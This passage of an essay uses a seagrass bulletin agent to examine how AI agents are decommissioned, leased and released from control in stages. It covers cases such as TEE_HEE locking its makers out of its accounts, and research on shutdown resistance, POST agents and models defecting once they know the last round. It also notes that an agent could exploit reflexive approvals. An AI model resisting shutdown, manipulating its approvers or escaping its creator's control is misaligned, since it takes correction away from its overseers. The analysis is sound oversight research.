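P = P_prop ∩ B

Evidence of good performance can give the agent more of the authority that B allows, but only the user can replace B. Zhang and Zhang insist on this because the test results and work history used to make that decision often come from the agent's own session. They prove that the agent cannot exceed B if an external monitor checks every protected action and correctly bounds its effects, but they don't prove that those actions are wise. For the bulletin, B might permit one mailing a week and no payments, however good the agent's first six months had been.

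### Closing an agent down

A lot of work has to be finished by the end date on a lease. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may have delegated tasks, scheduled future actions or launched programs that run without it. Stopping the agent can also trigger new activity if another program is set to act when the agent's regular signal stops, so someone has to disable that program first.

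The owner therefore begins by finding out what the agent does and who depends on it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends examining the last 60 days of activity, since the owner's assumptions may be wrong. The biologist might discover that the coastal charity copies the bulletin into its own planning database. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* includes a "deprecated" stage, in which an agent still runs but nobody may connect anything new to it. This stage is a good time to tell the charity, the library and the subscribers when the bulletin will end and what will replace it.

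*Safe AI Evaluation* says that if the service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the old agent stops. If the service doesn't have to continue, the owner has to decide what happens to unfinished work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a revocation to block new delegated work and to specify how the system will handle operations in progress. If the bulletin has reached 200 of its 400 subscribers when the lease expires, the sensible rule is to let that mailing finish and allow no others.

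An agent should lose its authority before its memory. In *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that can extend themselves, retiring an agent removes its running program and its permissions, starting with the most deeply nested sub-agents. A separate step removes its memory later. The owner also needs to end the agent's access to each outside service. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that every agent should have its own key, so the owner can trace unexpected charges to the right agent and disable its access at the provider. Will Pocknell of the IT company Insight warned about settings that make one cloud platform accept credentials from another, because an intruder can use them to gain access after the agent is gone.

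Revoking access to a session still leaves an account that someone could use again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, therefore treats deprovisioning, or removing the account itself, as a separate step. The owner must also transfer or shut down the resources the agent controlled. The bulletin's web address should go to a successor or stay with the university, so that a stranger can't buy it and write to the subscribers.

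Records should outlast the agent. AOS calls for a final state and evidence of what happened, instead of just deleting the process. Bourgault suggests archiving prompts and other material so that the company can restore the agent quickly. Pocknell, by contrast, describes removing nearly every trace of the agent. An archive with no working credentials addresses most of both concerns, although private data in it may still need an earlier deletion date.

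Closing down an agent cannot recall the emails it has already sent. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that retired systems continue to influence people's decisions and trust, so removing a model does not remove all its risks. If the bulletin misreported a study in March, the charity may still be relying on the error next year. The bulletin's last issue can list known mistakes.

### Routine renewals and badly timed endings

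Many owners will renew without thinking. South warns that people faced with thousands of authorization requests will approve them by reflex, and shorter terms mean more requests. A company with 200 agents would have about 2,400 renewals a year on 30-day terms, or nearly ten every working day, compared with 800 on quarterly terms. Shorter terms may therefore make reviews worse, and an agent that writes a harmless bulletin probably needs less frequent review than one that can make payments.

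An end date that cannot be extended helps because even an owner who approves every renewal must eventually create a new agent, though replacing agents can become routine too. Cyber Daily suggests counting the permissions, connections and agents removed in each round of renewals. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A company that has renewed 500 leases without changing any of them is probably not reviewing them.

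The date may also fall at a bad time. An agent that controls the oxygen in a laboratory's seagrass tanks, for example, could kill the plants by stopping. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts for cases where ending an agent would cause large losses. These contracts narrow the agent's powers instead of revoking them, with notice periods that the parties agree in advance. The tank agent could lose its power to change the settings but keep the pumps running until a technician arrived.

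Under the stricter rule in the *ERC-8370* discussion, renewing the reviewer's clock cancels every outstanding signed approval at once. The developer rejected a grace period because exceptions would make the boundary negotiable, so people doing routine maintenance must request new approvals. This is reasonable for payments that can wait a day, but not for an oxygen supply. A lease can accommodate both by ending the agent's authority to start new work on a fixed date and granting it a short list of powers for winding down. Planning for a known date is easier than coping with an emergency stop, though the agent may behave differently if it also knows the date.

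### What a successor should inherit

The best practical reason for running an agent indefinitely was to preserve its experience, but a fixed term need not erase that experience. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a lasting identity record with narrow, short-lived authority. *ERC-8269*, another draft for Ethereum, puts an expiring lease on an agent's "body" while its memory and identity persist. The bulletin agent could keep its name and its notes from a hundred issues, and receive new keys every month.

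But anything that preserves the agent's knowledge can also preserve its faults. The Spore.fun agent that came to believe it owned "Betty's token" would have passed that belief to any successor that inherited its memory. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a repair may have to cover the original memory and the summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions and saved plans derived from it. The survey advises isolating the affected material and tracing its origin before deleting anything, because hasty deletion can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

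*Knowledge Inheritance* (2026), a design document for agents with limited lifetimes, offers a compromise. At the end of its life, an agent cuts its stored knowledge to at most 2,048 entries, and its successor treats them with less confidence than the original agent did. The lower confidence gives the successor a reason to check what it inherits. However, the original agent could still pass on a false entry it was confident in, and would discard some useful detail.

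*ERC-8370* applies a stricter rule to reputation. A child agent inherits its parent's restrictions and blind spots but not its reputation, so it has to earn trust from the beginning. *ERC-8370* concedes that this slows down honest agents as well as bad ones. But the rule accounts for the fact that a parent and child with the same weaknesses provide less evidence than two independent agents would.

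For the bulletin, the biologist could give the new agent the subscriber list and the readers' corrections, then have it rebuild its other notes from the original papers. Comparing a few issues from the old and new agents would expose some errors. But if both run on the same model, they may misread a study in the same way, and only a different model or a person who knows seagrass is likely to notice.

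## The case for releasing control in stages

The bulletin agent's lease lapsed as intended when the biologist changed jobs. But the 400 subscribers still wanted a Friday bulletin, and the university library might have been glad to run it. If the biologist had begun handing the agent over in January, a librarian could have answered the renewal questions in June.

Supporters of staged release think that control should pass a piece at a time to whoever has shown they can handle it, and that the creator should be able to reverse every step except perhaps the last.

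Creators can try arrangements that they don't yet trust if they can take control back. Suppose that letting the library choose topics for two years would save the biologist four hours a month if it went well, and add ten hours a month of repairs if it went badly. If the biologist could never take the power back, the handover would be worthwhile only if its chance of going well were above 71%. If the biologist would notice trouble and take the power back after two months, a chance of about 17% would be enough. This works only if creators notice problems and if taking back control stops the damage, which it can't do for an email already sent to 400 people.

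Anthropic takes a similar view of its own models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, and wants to avoid doing so for now where possible.

### What a creator can release

Control of an agent consists of several powers, and a creator can release one while keeping the others.

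| Power | What its release could mean for the bulletin | How the biologist could recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | The agent mails each issue without anyone reading it first | Restore the approval step |
| Choosing goals | The library, or the agent, decides to cover mangroves as well | Rewrite the instructions |
| Accounts | Someone else has the passwords to the mailing service and website | Reset the passwords, if the recovery address is still the biologist's |
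| Money | Subscriptions go into a fund that the biologist cannot draw on | Ask for the unspent part back |
| Changing the program | The library's engineers, or the agent, can edit the code | Restore a saved copy, if the biologist can still reach the host |
| Stopping the agent | The biologist can no longer shut it down | Ask whoever now has the switch |

The hosting account should be among the last controls the biologist releases, because while they hold it they can undo most other mistakes by stopping the agent and restarting an older copy. Letting the agent change its own program is riskier than it looks, because it may then be able to remove the approval step or raise its own spending cap.

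A creator can also release a power without meaning to. If the biologist clicks "send" every Friday without opening the draft, the agent is already publishing unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that a misaligned agent could exploit this kind of reflexive approval by gradually leading an inattentive user to accept riskier actions.

### Two scales of independence

*Levels of Autonomy*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives advice and asks for changes while the agent does the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent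 only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Qu and colleagues instead rank agents by how much they depend on a sponsor. A level 1 agent uses its sponsor's accounts, computing and means of payment. A level 2 agent has its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular host. A level 3 agent can also set up copies of itself elsewhere, so shutting down one machine does not end it. A level 4 agent can revise its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change, and no longer needs its developer at all.

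An agent can be high on one scale and low on the other. If the bulletin agent publishes with only a human observer, but the biologist still pays for everything and controls the hosting account, the agent is at the top of the Knight Institute's scale and the bottom of the other. Conversely, a profitable agent with its own wallet could ask a person to approve every payment.

The two scales also differ in how easily a creator can return an agent to a lower level. A biologist who has only been observing can start approving issues again. But once an agent reaches level 3 of Qu and colleagues' scale, no single party can easily stop it, so there may be nobody who can return it to a lower level. A "fully autonomous" agent therefore has an off-switch on one scale but no reliable one on Qu and colleagues' scale.

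Neither scale has a level at which the agent chooses its own goals. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents whose developer sets the main objective, such as earning a steady income. Even at level 4, the agent changes only how it pursues that objective. Qu and colleagues say they chose this limit to analyse risk and do not recommend it as a design. They add that agents able to rewrite their own objectives would raise different, poorly understood problems.

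### Paying its own way

An agent reaches Qu and colleagues' level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost. The bulletin agent takes in $60 a month and spends $50, so it meets the break-even condition.

This condition for release is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the period measured. If the 30 paying readers each paid $24 every January instead of $2 a month, the agent would take in $720 a year against costs of $600, but it would earn nothing from February to December. It could keep running only by saving most of January's income, and Qu and colleagues have their agent keep a reserve for bad periods and failed work. The result also depends on prices. In the earlier example, model calls cost $25 a month, so a 40% rise in their price would use up the whole $10 surplus.

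A profitability condition also doesn't cover how the agent earns its money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its behaviour to maximize revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than legitimate work, even if its developer never intended that. A creator who promises an agent independence once it becomes profitable should also set a condition on its conduct.

Qu and colleagues describe three ways a developer can divide the money with the agent and its copies. Suppose the bulletin adds Spanish and Portuguese editions, each run by its own copy of the agent.

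- With independent wallets, each edition keeps everything it earns, and the developer has no income from it and no financial hold over it.
- With a shared wallet, all the editions pay into and draw on one fund that the developer set up. The developer benefits from their work and can hold them back by withdrawing the money.
- With dual wallets, each edition pays its costs from a private wallet and sends part of any surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. If the threshold were $200 and the share were half, an edition with $260 would send $30.

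Qu and colleagues expect shared and dual wallets to appear first because they pay the developer, though independent wallets best protect the agent from interference. For a staged release, the shared wallet has the advantage of leaving the developer a means of recall. With dual wallets, the developer keeps an income but has much less control, and so could go on profiting from an agent they can no longer stop.

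### TEE_HEE

In 2024 members of Nous Research, an AI company, and of the crypto group Teleport/Flashbots released an agent called TEE_HEE, which had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. The team objected that nobody could tell whether a person was secretly writing the posts on other supposedly autonomous accounts. A developer's promise to forget the password would not settle this, because people cannot forget things on purpose and nobody else could check whether they had.

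The team therefore ran the agent inside a trusted execution environment and had it lock them out. They gave the agent an email address and password. It checked that the email account had no recovery option and changed the password to one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address it now controlled. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended every open session. It then obtained a token for posting and posted every 30 minutes. The agent did not need to take over the wallet, because it had generated the key itself.

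As proof of all this, the processor signed a certificate containing a fingerprint of the running program and the name of the X account. The program could produce a certificate with that name only after it had taken over the account. The source code was public, so anyone could in principle build the program and compare fingerprints, but the post announcing the agent still had "TODO" in place of some of the links a reader would need.

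The takeover was temporary. Seven days after launch, the program printed the account's credentials to a log its makers could read, so they could recover the account or give it to another AI. Nous Research does not describe a similar return of the wallet's key. If the machine had failed, any money in the wallet would probably have been lost.

The makers could also still stop the agent by cutting power to the single machine it ran on, though they couldn't edit its posts or its memory. They also had to trust OpenRouter, an outside service that passed the agent's requests to a language model. If OpenRouter had returned text other than the model's, TEE_HEE would have posted it, and the certificate would still have been valid.

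TEE_HEE reversed the usual order of a staged release. It received its accounts all at once, without earning them, and gave one back on a fixed date regardless of how it had behaved. This suits an experiment in proving independence. A creator could also use the method to give users like the coastal charity a known period without interference, then take back control.

### Truth Terminal

Nous Research's main example of an agent whose independence nobody could verify was Truth Terminal, owned by the researcher and artist Andy Ayrey. According to a 2025 profile in the online magazine Pirate Wires, Ayrey wanted to train an AI version of himself on his conversations with Claude, but a coding error filled the training data with remarks that Claude had refused to go along with. This produced a crude, attention-seeking character that said it didn't want to be deleted. In July 2024 Ayrey gave it an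 account on X, where the investor Marc Andreessen offered it $50,000 in bitcoin.

Truth Terminal was not ready to handle money when Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin. It invented an address, according to MDZ's Spanish-language column *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*. Anything sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet, connected it to the agent and corrected the post. Truth Terminal then paid Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator.

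An anonymous programmer then made a cryptocurrency token out of one of the agent's running jokes, the agent promoted it, and the token's total value passed $1 billion. Strangers sent the agent tokens, hoping it would mention them. MDZ puts the agent's holdings at $66 million at their peak, but says Ayrey never gave it access to the wallet that held them. The crypto news site Blockworks also reported at the time that Truth Terminal could not sign transactions.

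Accounts differ on how freely Truth Terminal posts. MDZ says that Ayrey's code lets it read and post on its own, whereas Nous Research describes a person copying its replies and pasting them into X. In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview, Ayrey says that he selects among the branches of text the model produces, and that he is unsure where the agent is in this process. He told Pirate Wires that he doesn't let it tweet some things. He also built a filter to limit its contact with crypto promoters, after a stranger got it to post about a token by threatening to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. On these accounts, Ayrey has not fully released even the power to approve single actions, the first in the table.

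However, Ayrey has transferred the agent's property to a foundation. The crypto site CryptoRank reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the agent's wallet and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) announced on January 23 that the new foundation would manage both. A finance committee had already discussed how to handle the tokens without disrupting the market, and accepted a private offer for some. The foundation can hire staff and buy processors, and it can make contracts for the agent through human custodians. CoinGape, another crypto site, reports that Ayrey assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the agent's representatives and advocates, and as training data.

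Ayrey called these measures short-term, and his goal for 2025 was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity". The foundation now manages the assets. According to MDZ, it is a non-profit called the Truth Collective, and it manages them because no legal framework allows the agent to do so. None of these reports describes the agent taking over the wallets. So far, control has passed from Ayrey to a group of people he chose.

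That step matters because a committee can outlast its founder and disagree with him. It is much less clear what would justify the next step. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he hopes the agent will invest in his company and join its board once it grows out of "teenagehood", a condition that nobody else could check. He also has a personal stake in the decision, because the agent has repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

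### The view that control should never be fully released

Some researchers would rule out the last step however well the earlier ones had gone. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risk to people rises as they cede control. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, released in September 2026, likewise ranks human control above autonomy.

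Mitchell and colleagues use a third scale, based on what the model may do inside the program. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's answer. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, which tools to use, and whether to continue for another step. They call an agent fully autonomous only at the top level, where it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". Below that level, developers decide what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting strangers. An agent that writes its own code might get around a safeguard in a way no developer foresaw.

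They collected descriptions of agents from product pages, surveys, case studies and news articles, and examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values. They judged that dangers to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy, though some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow too. They found no clear benefit that required full autonomy, and recommended agents over which people keep some control. The analysis covers what could happen and doesn't count what has happened, so it is better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how steeply it rises.

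Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good reason to keep somebody who can overrule the system, but that person need not be the creator. If the biologist gives the off-switch to the library, a person can still stop the agent, so Mitchell and colleagues' objection hardly applies.

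Their definition also doesn't cover every way of releasing control. A coding agent that writes programs all day inside a restricted environment stays within its constraints, so it isn't fully autonomous in their sense. TEE_HEE wasn't either, because its program was fixed, even though its makers had no access to its accounts for a week. Their argument is strongest against letting an agent change its own program, and weaker against lending it an account until a known date.

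*Levels of Autonomy* gives two cases in which letting an agent run without human intervention (level 5) might be justified. In one, the material is so complex that human intervention makes the results worse. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. But a level 5 agent still has an emergency off-switch, and neither case is a reason to remove it.

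Qu and colleagues expect that some people will build self-sovereign agents anyway, for profit or as an experiment, and that controls by governments and cloud companies will make them rarer but won't prevent them. This prediction, like the case for tolerating such agents, gives the biologist no reason to make one.

Users who fear interference by the creator don't usually need an irrevocable release. The creator can give the off-switch to someone those users trust, under published rules about when to use it. Making the agent impossible to stop would give users slightly more assurance, but nobody could then act when it goes wrong. On present evidence, that risk outweighs the added assurance, and most of the benefits of staged release come before that final step.

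### What a release plan has to specify

A sound plan states in advance the test for each step, who decides whether the agent and the recipient have passed it, how to take back control, and what the final step is.

The test should be one that other people can check. "Twenty issues without a serious error" is too vague to check until the biologist defines a serious error, perhaps as one that misstates a study's main finding. *Levels of Autonomy* suggests a way to measure how much help an agent needs. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a pass mark, they add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. Suppose the pass mark is nine acceptable issues out of ten. If the bulletin agent produces six unaided and nine when someone approves its choice of papers, it still needs an approver. This shows what the agent can do during the evaluation,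 but it is harder to tell whether it would behave as well after release.

The recipient needs a test too. Before the library takes over, a librarian should stop the agent, restart it from a backup and correct a faulty issue without the biologist's help.

Someone with no stake in the outcome should decide whether to give an agent more control. This rules out the agent and often its creator. *Levels of Autonomy* proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". The developer submits the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and the body runs its own private tests before certifying that level as the maximum. The certificate covers one combination of model, tools and setting, so the developer has to renew it when any of these changes, though a small change might need only a quick review. *Levels of Autonomy* names the UK AI Security Institute and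 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as possible issuers. For an agent that produces a seagrass bulletin, a librarian from another department could make the decision instead.

Recall needs a named person with working access and a time limit for acting. The biologist might keep the recovery address for the mailing account and a recent copy of the program, and test both once at each stage. An untested recall may fail for trivial reasons, such as a verification code sent to an old phone.

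For the bulletin agent, a plan might look like this, with the librarian from another department deciding whether each condition has been met.

| Step | What the library receives | Condition | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choice of topics | 20 issues without a serious error | The biologist rewrites the instructions |
| 2 | Approval of each issue, and a login for the mailing service | 10 more such issues on the library's topics, and a librarian has stopped and restarted the agent | The biologist cancels the login |
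| 3 | The subscription money, and permission to edit the program | A year in which subscriptions cover the costs | The biologist restores a saved copy, and the library returns unspent money |
| 4 | The hosting account and the off-switch | Three months in which the biologist has not had to step in | None for the biologist, but the library can stop the agent at any time |

The plan should also cover what happens if a condition is never met. If the library passes the second step and then loses interest, the biologist could remain responsible for a half-released agent for years. A deadline prevents this, because the agent's keys expire and the bulletin closes if the library has not taken over the hosting account within three years of the first step.

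## How agents behave when they expect to be stopped

If the bulletin agent has a lease or a handover deadline, it can probably find out its end date, which will be in its notes or in an email from the library. A language model that reads "this agent stops on December 27" can take the date into account when it decides how to work on December 20. Someone may also message the agent in the middle of a job, telling it to stop at once. Its creator therefore needs to know whether an end date changes how it behaves beforehand, and whether it will stop when told to.

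### Why a known last round matters

Suppose the bulletin agent swaps summaries every week with an agent that runs a newsletter about kelp. Each can check its summaries carefully, or skip the checking and still use the other's work. If both are careful, each scores 3 points that week. If both are careless, each scores 1. If only one is careless, it scores 5 and its partner scores 0. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its partner does, an agent scores more that week by being careless, yet both score more if both are careful than if both are careless.

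When the exchange repeats, a partner can punish carelessness. Suppose the kelp agent follows a strategy called Grim Trigger: it is careful until the bulletin agent lets it down once, and careless in every week after that. Let δ be the chance, each week, that there will be another week. The bulletin agent's expected total is

- 3 / (1 − δ) if it is always careful
- 5 + δ / (1 − δ) if it is careless from the start

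Careful work scores at least as well as carelessness when δ, the chance that the exchange continues each week, is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At 90%, careful work scores 30 points on average and carelessness scores 14. At 25%, careful work scores 4 points and carelessness about 5.3, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters carelessness.

Now suppose both agents know that the exchange ends after exactly ten weeks. In week ten, nobody can retaliate later, so both are careless. Being careful in week nine therefore earns nothing in week ten, so both are careless in week nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier week. It predicts ten weeks of carelessness, which gives each agent 10 points instead of 30.

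The prediction assumes that each agent cares only about its own score, expects the other to reason the same way, and gives no weight to anything after week ten. People don't fit this prediction well. In experiments with a known number of rounds, they typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

### What language models do in the last round

Language models differ a great deal in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the rules, the full history and the total number of rounds. It labeled the options with random letters so that a model could not simply recognize the word "cooperate".

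In games of ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also fell to zero in the last round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, so its rate had little room to fall at the end.

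Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction. Their decline in cooperation from almost 100% may also be unrelated to the end of the game. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 57% of the time in any round after one in which six out of ten opponents had cooperated. Gemini's sudden drop in cooperation between rounds nine and ten is much better evidence that the end of the game affected behavior.

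These percentages are imprecise. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and only once for each combination of game and opponent. The round-by-round figures also combine the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and earlier releases were a poor guide to later ones. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% to 57% over several versions. If an engineer connects a new model to the bulletin agent halfway through its term, the agent's conduct in the first half may be of little use in predicting how it will act at the end.

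The length of a game can matter even when nobody knows which round will be the last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), language models played the prisoner's dilemma in tournaments against each other and ten classic strategies. The payoffs were the same as in the kelp example. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the prompt stated that chance.

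| Chance that each round is the last | Value of δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour roughly follows the theory, with its cooperation collapsing once the chance of another round (δ) is below 0.5. This helped it spread, because strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of the tournament. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while OpenAI's model was eliminated. The 96% cooperation rate of OpenAI's model may partly reflect how it opens a match, since matches lasted only 1.3 rounds on average and gave it little chance to retaliate.

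Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with small models that are now old. The results depended on the opponents as well as the horizon. Gemini's cooperation rose to 93% when most of the players were language models and the chance of ending was 10%.

Some models respond to the idea of an ending without working out what it implies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, of up to 32 billion parameters, in a game with four players. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but the group 0.6 better off. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less over time, whereas the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

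The models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they didn't defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that they had learned a general association between open-ended games and cooperation, rather than reasoning backwards from the final round. If so, a fixed term could make an agent built on such a model slightly less cooperative throughout, but not especially dangerous in its last week. An agent built on Gemini 3 Pro might show the opposite pattern.

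### From games to an agent with a job

None of these experiments involved an agent with real work and a real end date, so applying their results to the bulletin agent is an inference. The inference is weakest where the games differ most from the job. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximize their own score, whereas the biologist told the agent to inform seagrass researchers. The agent mostly deals with people who want its help and are not competing with it. A careless last issue would harm readers after the agent had gone, so an agent that cares about informing them has a reason to avoid one, no matter who runs the bulletin next.

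The inference is stronger for agents that bargain or trade, because their instructions may closely resemble those of the game. An agent that buys supplies from the same seller every month has less to gain from keeping its word in the final month. A seller who knows the end date may also treat the agent worse.

A creator can test for an end effect. The biologist could give two copies of the agent the same papers, tell only one that this is its last issue, and compare the summaries. But if 5% of summaries normally contain an error, the biologist would need about 430 summaries from each copy to reliably detect a rise to 10%.

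The end date can also be random, so that no round is known to be the last. An exchange that lasts exactly ten weeks and one with a 10% chance of ending each week have the same average length, but in theory only the second can sustain cooperation. The chance of ending has to stay low, as the 75% tournament showed. There must also be no latest possible date. Suppose the biologist secretly picks one of the next ten Fridays, and the agent knows the range. If the agent reaches the tenth Friday, it knows this is the last, and the backward reasoning starts again from there. The same applies to a lease with uncertain renewals but a fixed final date.

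An agent with no latest end date doesn't have a fixed term in the ordinary sense. A random ending is also worse for everyone else, because subscribers can't prepare for it and the library may receive a half-finished issue without notes. For the bulletin, it is better to keep the known end date and check the last few issues more carefully. If an agent handles money, its creator can also lower its spending limit before the end, so that it has less to gain from breaking a final promise.

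An agent whose goal extends beyond its own term has less reason to neglect its work in the last week. But the same goal may give it a reason to object to the term if it expects to do the work better than its successor.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent can resist being switched off even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because stopping would prevent it from pursuing its goal. If its only goal is to publish accurate summaries every Friday, it will publish fewer of them if it is stopped. The same reasoning applies to an agent that earns money or collects data. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals may seek the same means to achieve them. Continuing to operate is one of the most widely useful of these means.

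Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this falls well short of showing that agents will resist when it matters. One of an agent's goals may be to respect people's wishes. A request to stop also gives the agent new information. If the biologist urgently asks the bulletin agent to stop, the agent should think it more likely that its next issue would do harm. Thorstad argues that an agent's preference before the request therefore doesn't settle what it will do afterwards, and compares it to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

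The mathematical versions of the argument also depend on debatable assumptions. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, many goals give agents an incentive to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. It also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

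Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a related result by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, however strange those rewards are outside it. Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one before.

These objections weaken the claim that agents are likely to resist, but they don't remove the motive to resist. Whether an agent acts on that motive depends on what else it has learned to value, which developers can't yet check reliably.

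### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a safeguard that doesn't require an agent to have good values. Developers would train the agent to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer a good ten-week run of the bulletin to a bad one, but it would have no preference between either of them and a five-week run.

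"Prefer" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. This pattern is not strange, but no single score for each flavour could produce it.

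Thornley argues that a POST agent would not resist shutdown half the time, even though it chooses at random between long and short lives. Real decisions never offer a choice between a certain long life and a certain short one, because every option leaves some chance that the agent will be stopped early and some chance that it won't. The agent therefore compares its options separately for each length of life.

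Suppose the bulletin agent can either spend all its effort on the bulletin (option A) or divert some of it to making an early stop less likely (option B). The values measure how much good work the agent gets done.

| | Value if stopped early | Value if not stopped early | Chance of an early stop | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 |
| Option B | 1 | 9 | 10% | 8.2 |

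An ordinary maximizer of expected value picks B, because its expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, compared with 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for A. A POST agent picks A, because A is better by one point whether or not the agent is stopped early. B's only advantage is that it makes the agent less likely to be stopped early, and a POST agent gives that no weight.

Often neither option is better at every length. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will then add up the values for each length and ignore their probabilities. It chooses X over Y when

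Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected value of option X if the agent's life has length l. In the table, the sums are 12 for A and 10 for B. The rule still allows the agent to plan ahead. Suppose it can earn $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow. If someone stops it tonight, the totals are $1 and $0. If it continues, they are $1 and $3. The sums are 2 and 3, so it makes the investment.

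### Where POST could fail

The rule makes agents reckless about being stopped. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can add $1 to its user's account by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing makes it 99% likely that someone will shut the agent down before it can earn another $100. The agent steals, because $2 is more than $1 if it is stopped and $102 is more than $101 if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft, since it won't resist. That is reasonable if the first offence is small and somebody notices it. But because a POST agent doesn't act to avoid being stopped, its creator can't keep it honest by threatening not to renew it.

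An agent might also obstruct its off-switch by accident while pursuing another aim, so Thornley recommends having several separate ways to stop it. An agent that can commit in advance to behave differently after good and bad news is a harder problem. Suppose its total in a long life will be 5 if the news is good and 2 if the news is bad. By making long lives more common after good news, the agent can raise the average value of a long life without raising either total. In Thornley's example, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.3, and a POST agent would choose this if committing did not lower its totals. Thornley expects such commitments to lower the totals and to be rare, which is plausible for today's agents but harder to guarantee for more capable ones.

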